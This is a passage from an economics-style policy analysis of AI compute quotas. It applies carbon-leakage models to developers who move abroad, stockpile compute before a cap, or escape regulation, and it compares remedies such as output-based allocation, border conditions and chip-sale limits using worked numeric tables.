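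A steady price becomes more valuable if leakage increases at a growing rate as the price rises. Suppose developers report 2 units of restraint for every $1 of quota price, and the leakage rate is the price in dollars divided by 200.

| Quota price | Reported restraint | Displaced use | True cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at $50 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| $20 or $80, equally often | 100 on average | 34 on average | 66 on average |

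The average price and the average restraint are the same, but the volatile market loses another 9 units. Volatility could instead reduce average leakage if escape routes filled up, for example because few foreign data centres had chips to rent. A high price would then displace little more compute than a moderate one.

Leakage also changes how the regulator should respond to a surge in demand. If a breakthrough makes each unit of compute worth $10 more and also $10 more harmful, a regulator facing no leakage should hold the quota fixed and let the price rise by $10. With 30% leakage and *m* = 1, the best price rises by only $7. The regulator should therefore issue slightly more quota, because keeping it fixed would push some of the extra compute use abroad. Better control of escaped use lets the regulator be stricter during such surges, when strictness is most useful.

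### When developers leave for good

The calculations so far assume leakage is reversible, so escaped use returns when the price falls. This is reasonable for rented chips but not for a company that moves its headquarters, staff and data centres. *Carbon leakage* (Ahlvik and Liski, 2017) models a production unit that either stays or moves entirely, and the regulator can neither regulate nor tax it after it moves.

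In a new example, ten developers each need 10 units of quota a year and look two years ahead. At a steady price of $50 million a unit, quota costs each of them $1 billion over the two years. Moving abroad costs the most mobile developer $1.1 billion, the next $1.2 billion, and so on up to $2 billion, so none of them moves.

If the price rises to $75 million and developers expect it to stay there, the bill is $1.5 billion and four of them leave. If it later falls to $25 million, none of them return, because they have already paid to move and would have to buy quota again. Equal rises and falls in the price therefore cause a permanent loss.

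Announcing a tighter quota can have the same effect. If the price is $50 million this year but developers expect $100 million next year, the two-year bill is again $1.5 billion. Four developers leave now, before the quota has tightened, and they stay away even if the regulator later relents. This is a drawback of publishing a steep schedule years in advance. Smaller yearly steps reduce the risk, as does requiring companies to hold quota for their computing abroad.

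### Stockpiling before a cap

Developers can also escape a quota by using more compute before it takes effect. They can store what the compute produces, though not GPU-hours, which are lost if unused. A developer that expects a cap can bring forward large training runs, generate synthetic data and finish experiments while compute is still unrestricted.

SB 27 would take effect nearly four months after its introduction. Suppose a company that normally devotes 64% of its compute to research raised that share to 80% for those months, using idle chips and compute meant for customers. The extra research would equal about four months of the research allowed under a 15% cap, so the company would begin the capped period with results the cap was supposed to delay.

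Free allocation based on past use gives developers another reason to use more compute in the base year. If each developer's yearly quota is 80% of its base-year use, each extra unit used in that year brings 4 units of quota over five years. The regulator should therefore base free quota on use before anyone publicly proposed the cap, or auction the quota.

To discourage early training, the regulator could also reduce a developer's first quota by the amount of compute it has used since the announcement. This would require records from before the law took effect and might face legal challenges. A shorter notice period is simpler but gives honest developers less time to adjust. Chip quotas have a similar problem, because buyers who expect a quota will order early and keep the chips for years.

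### Three years with 20% leakage

The earlier schedule of shrinking quotas would let effective compute double each year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, provided that no compute use escaped the quota. Suppose instead that 20% of the gap between business-as-usual use and the quota escapes, and that business-as-usual use is 100, 250 and 625 units in successive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
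|---|---|---|---|
| Business-as-usual use | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| Quota | 100 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| Escaped use | 0 | 36.7 | 116.1 |
| Total use | 100 | 103.3 | 160.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Effective use | 100 | 310 | 1,445 |
| Target for effective use | 100 | 200 | 400 |

The leakage rate is the same in both later years, but escaped use triples because the gap widens. By year three, more than twice as much compute is outside the quota as inside it.

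Let *T* be the physical compute that meets the target, and *B* business-as-usual use. The regulator needs a quota *q* such that *q* + ℓ(*B* − *q*) = *T*, which gives

*q* = (*T* − ℓ*B*)/(1 − ℓ).

In year two this gives a quota of (66.7 − 50)/0.8 = 20.8 units, less than a third of the original. Subtracting last year's estimate of escaped use, 36.7 units, isn't enough, because it leaves a quota of 30 and the tighter quota causes another 7.3 units to escape. Repeating the correction eventually brings the quota down to 20.8. Developers who obey the rules would bear the whole reduction.

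In year three the formula gives a negative quota. Even with no legal use, 125 units would escape, and their effective use would be 1,125, against a target of 400. A zero quota would meet the target only if leakage were below 44.4/625, or about 7%. That limit is 27% in year two and 2% in year four, so cutting the quota can offset less leakage each year.

In the table, one assumption changes at a time, while the targets and announced quotas stay the same. The last two columns give the quota that would meet each year's target.

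| Assumption changed | Effective use, year 2 (target 200) | Effective use, year 3 (target 400) | Quota needed, year 2 | Quota needed, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 1,445 | 20.8 | Impossible |
| Leakage is 10% | 255 | 923 | 46.3 | Impossible |
| Leakage is 5% | 228 | 661 | 57.0 | 13.9 |
| Business as usual doubles yearly | 280 | 1,040 | 33.3 | Impossible |
| Business as usual quadruples yearly | 400 | 3,200 | Impossible | Impossible |
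| Efficiency doubles yearly | 207 | 642 | 62.5 | Impossible |
| Efficiency grows fivefold yearly | 517 | 4,014 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Escaped users' algorithms are a year behind | 237 | 748 | 53.6 | 3.0 |
| At most 30 units can escape | 290 | 670 | 36.7 | 14.4 |

The year-three target can be met in only three of these cases, and only with a quota far below the announced 44.4 units. The case with older algorithms is realistic for small or isolated developers, but less so for a leading company that moves abroad with its staff and methods.

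In the original case, abolishing legal use in year three would reduce effective use by 320, while halving leakage and keeping the quota at 44.4 would reduce it by 522. The regulator would therefore do better to focus on inspections and foreign agreements than on eliminating the remaining quota.

These numbers also limit how much time a leaky quota can buy. Business-as-usual effective use grows 7.5-fold a year in the example, from 2.5-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency. If the quota is zero and a share ℓ escapes, total effective use follows the business-as-usual path with a delay of

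ln(1/ℓ)/ln(7.5) years.

That delay is just under ten months if ℓ is 20%, 18 months if it is 5%, and 27 months if it is 1%. The true delay could be longer, because better algorithms depend partly on experiments that the quota would stop. It could be shorter if leakage rose as developers found new ways around the quota. If the leakage rate is constant, even the strictest quota causes a one-off delay, after which effective use grows as fast as before.

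The regulator should therefore tie each step of the schedule to an estimate of leakage. If inspections and chip records suggest that leakage exceeds the limit for next year's target, the regulator should say that the target is out of reach and set the quota by the second-best rule instead. It should cut the legal quota towards zero only if developers' last legal units of compute are worth less than the harm that cutting them would avoid.

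### Comparing the remedies

Fischer and Fox (2012), in *Comparing policies to combat emissions leakage*, compare four ways to reduce carbon leakage: import charges, export rebates, the two combined, and rebates based on output. They conclude that no general ranking is possible and that none of the policies is certain to reduce global emissions. The main options for compute compare as follows.

| Remedy | Effect on quota price | Effect on leakage | Effect on total use |
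|---|---|---|---|
| Free quota tied to output | Lowers the net price of extra output | Reduces it | Legal use may rise, escaped use falls |
| Fixed free quota for staying | Little direct effect | Reduces relocation, but not lost sales | Falls if fewer developers leave |
| Quota required for market access | Raises it | Reduces it for models sold at home | Falls |
| Quota on chip sales | Lowers it, because chips cost more | Limits it to the chips available | Limits it, but slowly |
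| Wider membership | Depends on new members' quotas | Reduces it | Falls, most if careless users join |

#### Free quota tied to output

*Output-based allocations in pollution markets with uncertainty and self-selection* (Meunier, Montero and Ponssard, 2017) models the total number of allowances as a fixed amount plus α for each unit of output. If the allowance price is *r*, a firm earns α*r* in allowances for each extra unit it produces. Suppose an AI company needs one unit of compute to serve a customer, quota costs $100 a unit, and α is 0.3. Serving another customer earns the company $30 of quota, so the net quota cost is $70. The company then has less reason to turn customers away, so fewer of them go to an unregulated rival.

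Fowlie and Reguant (2020), in *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets*, calculate the best subsidy as the harm per unit of emissions, times the emissions per unit of foreign output, times the extra foreign output for each unit lost at home. If harm is $100, foreign and domestic compute are equally harmful, and rivals replace 30% of lost output, the subsidy is $30. The net price is $70, the same as under the second-best rule with *m* = 1. But a company that uses less compute per customer still saves the full $100, whereas simply cutting the quota price would reduce that saving too.

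That is an advantage for carbon but much less useful for compute, where better algorithms partly undo the cap. This remedy preserves the incentive to improve algorithms but weakens the incentive to use less compute. It is even worse for training, because the output is a new model, and a regulator trying to slow the arrival of dangerous models shouldn't give out quota for making them.

Output-based quotas are more suitable for inference. Bornstein and Bedi call it "AI leakage" when companies relocate to avoid allowance costs, and propose free allocation to prevent it. But their formula measures output in FLOP, so it rewards computing itself.

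Fowlie and Reguant point out that when the total is fixed, subsidising some industries with free quota raises costs for the others. If the total grows with output, the regulator issues more quota in a boom. Meunier and colleagues show that this can be worthwhile for pollution when output and allowance prices rise together, because it steadies the price. For compute, it would loosen the cap during a surge, even if nobody had checked whether the surge was dangerous.

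A limit on emissions per unit of output has a similar built-in subsidy. According to *Taxes and Trading versus Intensity Standards*, such a limit can beat even the best emissions tax when some polluters are unregulated, because it discourages output less. Larsen and Dean's cap on the share of compute used for research works similarly, because a company is allowed to do more research if it keeps more chips and customers at home.

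#### Fixed free quota for developers that stay

A regulator can discourage relocation without subsidising extra compute by giving each developer a fixed amount of free quota that it loses if it leaves. In the relocation example, 10 free units would cover a developer's whole bill, so even the most mobile developer would stay when the price rose to $75 million a unit. The free quota would not encourage it to use more compute, because it could sell each unit it didn't use for $75 million.

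Every developer will say it is about to leave. Ahlvik and Liski study a regulator that can't observe what moving or cutting emissions would cost each firm. They find that the regulator should let some firms leave, because keeping them all would mean overpaying those that would stay for less. For five European industries, the best policy allows leakage of 3–24% and still gives firms windfalls of €7.6 billion.

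Their best carbon price is also 21–32% higher than it would be without leakage. Firms decide whether to move by looking at their total bill, which a payment for staying can reduce. A high price combined with such a payment is most attractive to firms that can cut emissions cheaply, and those are the firms most worth keeping. The second-best rule, which this result seems to contradict, applies when firms stay but lose sales to rivals. A compute regulator may face both relocation and lost sales, so a threat to relocate is a better reason for free quota than for a lower price.

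#### Conditions on market access

A compute regulator could copy Europe's border charge by requiring quota for any model sold in its market. Suppose 60% of escaped compute goes into such models and all their developers comply. Leakage then falls from 20% to 8%, and effective use in year three falls from 1,445 to about 818. The quota price rises because foreign developers need part of the same 44.4 units.

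The other 40% is the weak point. Kay notes that border charges can't reach goods produced and consumed abroad. A sales rule also wouldn't reach a model that a foreign company used only for its own research, which may be the use the regulator fears most. The regulator would also need a foreign developer's training records, or a deliberately high default figure for developers that refused to provide them.

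Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli (2024) show in *The economics of carbon leakage mitigation policies* that a border charge puts domestic firms on equal terms with foreign rivals only in the home market, while export rebates can reverse leakage by replacing dirtier foreign goods. For compute, an export rebate would let a developer train a larger model if it sold the model abroad. That would reduce harm only if foreign customers would otherwise have used something considerably more dangerous.

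A border charge may not stop firms from moving. In the model from *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation*, a carbon tariff with an export rebate increases the incentive to relocate if the domestic firm's emissions per unit are less than half its foreign rival's. Global emissions still fall when the domestic firm moves, because the cleaner firm produces more and the dirtier one produces less. A careful AI developer that moved abroad could likewise displace careless ones, if it kept its safeguards when they were no longer required.

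*Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2012) compared carbon policies for the American cement industry, including production subsidies and border charges. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that all four ways of distributing permits made society worse off when a tonne of carbon dioxide did less than $40 of damage, because lost cement production and leakage outweighed the benefits of lower emissions. Above $40, a border charge and free permits tied to output both brought gains. Like cement, frontier AI has few producers and faces competition from outside, so a leaky compute quota is worth having only if the harm it prevents is large.

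#### Quotas on chips

A limit on chip sales affects users who escape a compute quota, because smugglers and foreign data centres need the same chips. If the limit kept escaped use to 30 units, effective use in year three would be 670 units instead of 1,445.

The chip limit would have to cover sales to everyone. With the world's chip supply fixed, the limit would determine total use, and a quota on the regulator's own developers would affect only who did the computing. The limit would also restrict harmless uses.

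Limiting chip sales would also work slowly. World AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year, so new chips make up about 62% of the total each year if few old ones retire. Halting all sales would stop this growth, but existing chips would keep running, and better algorithms would make them more useful. Chip limits are therefore better at preventing future leakage than at reversing existing leakage.

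#### Wider membership

Bringing more countries into the quota reduces leakage, but less than proportionally. In Kay's model, when a carbon tax raises the world price of a good, unregulated polluters produce more, clean producers produce more and consumers buy less. The leakage rate is the unregulated polluters' share of this response. If the rate is 20%, or 1 part in 5, and half of the unregulated polluters join and accept a fixed cap, the rest account for 0.5 parts in 4.5, or 11%. To get below the 7% limit for year three, about 70% of the original unregulated polluters would have to join, even before counting the new members' own growth.

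Which countries join matters as much as how many. Suppose the 20% leakage is divided equally between careful users, with *m* = 1, and careless users, with *m* = 3. Then *m*ℓ is 0.4, and the best price for harm of $100 is $60. If the careful users join, the remaining 11% leakage all goes to careless users, so *m*ℓ falls only to 0.33 and the best price rises only to $67. If the careless users join instead, *m*ℓ falls to 0.11 and the best price rises to $89. An agreement among countries that already trust one another is easier to reach, but it may do little about the compute that most needs controlling.
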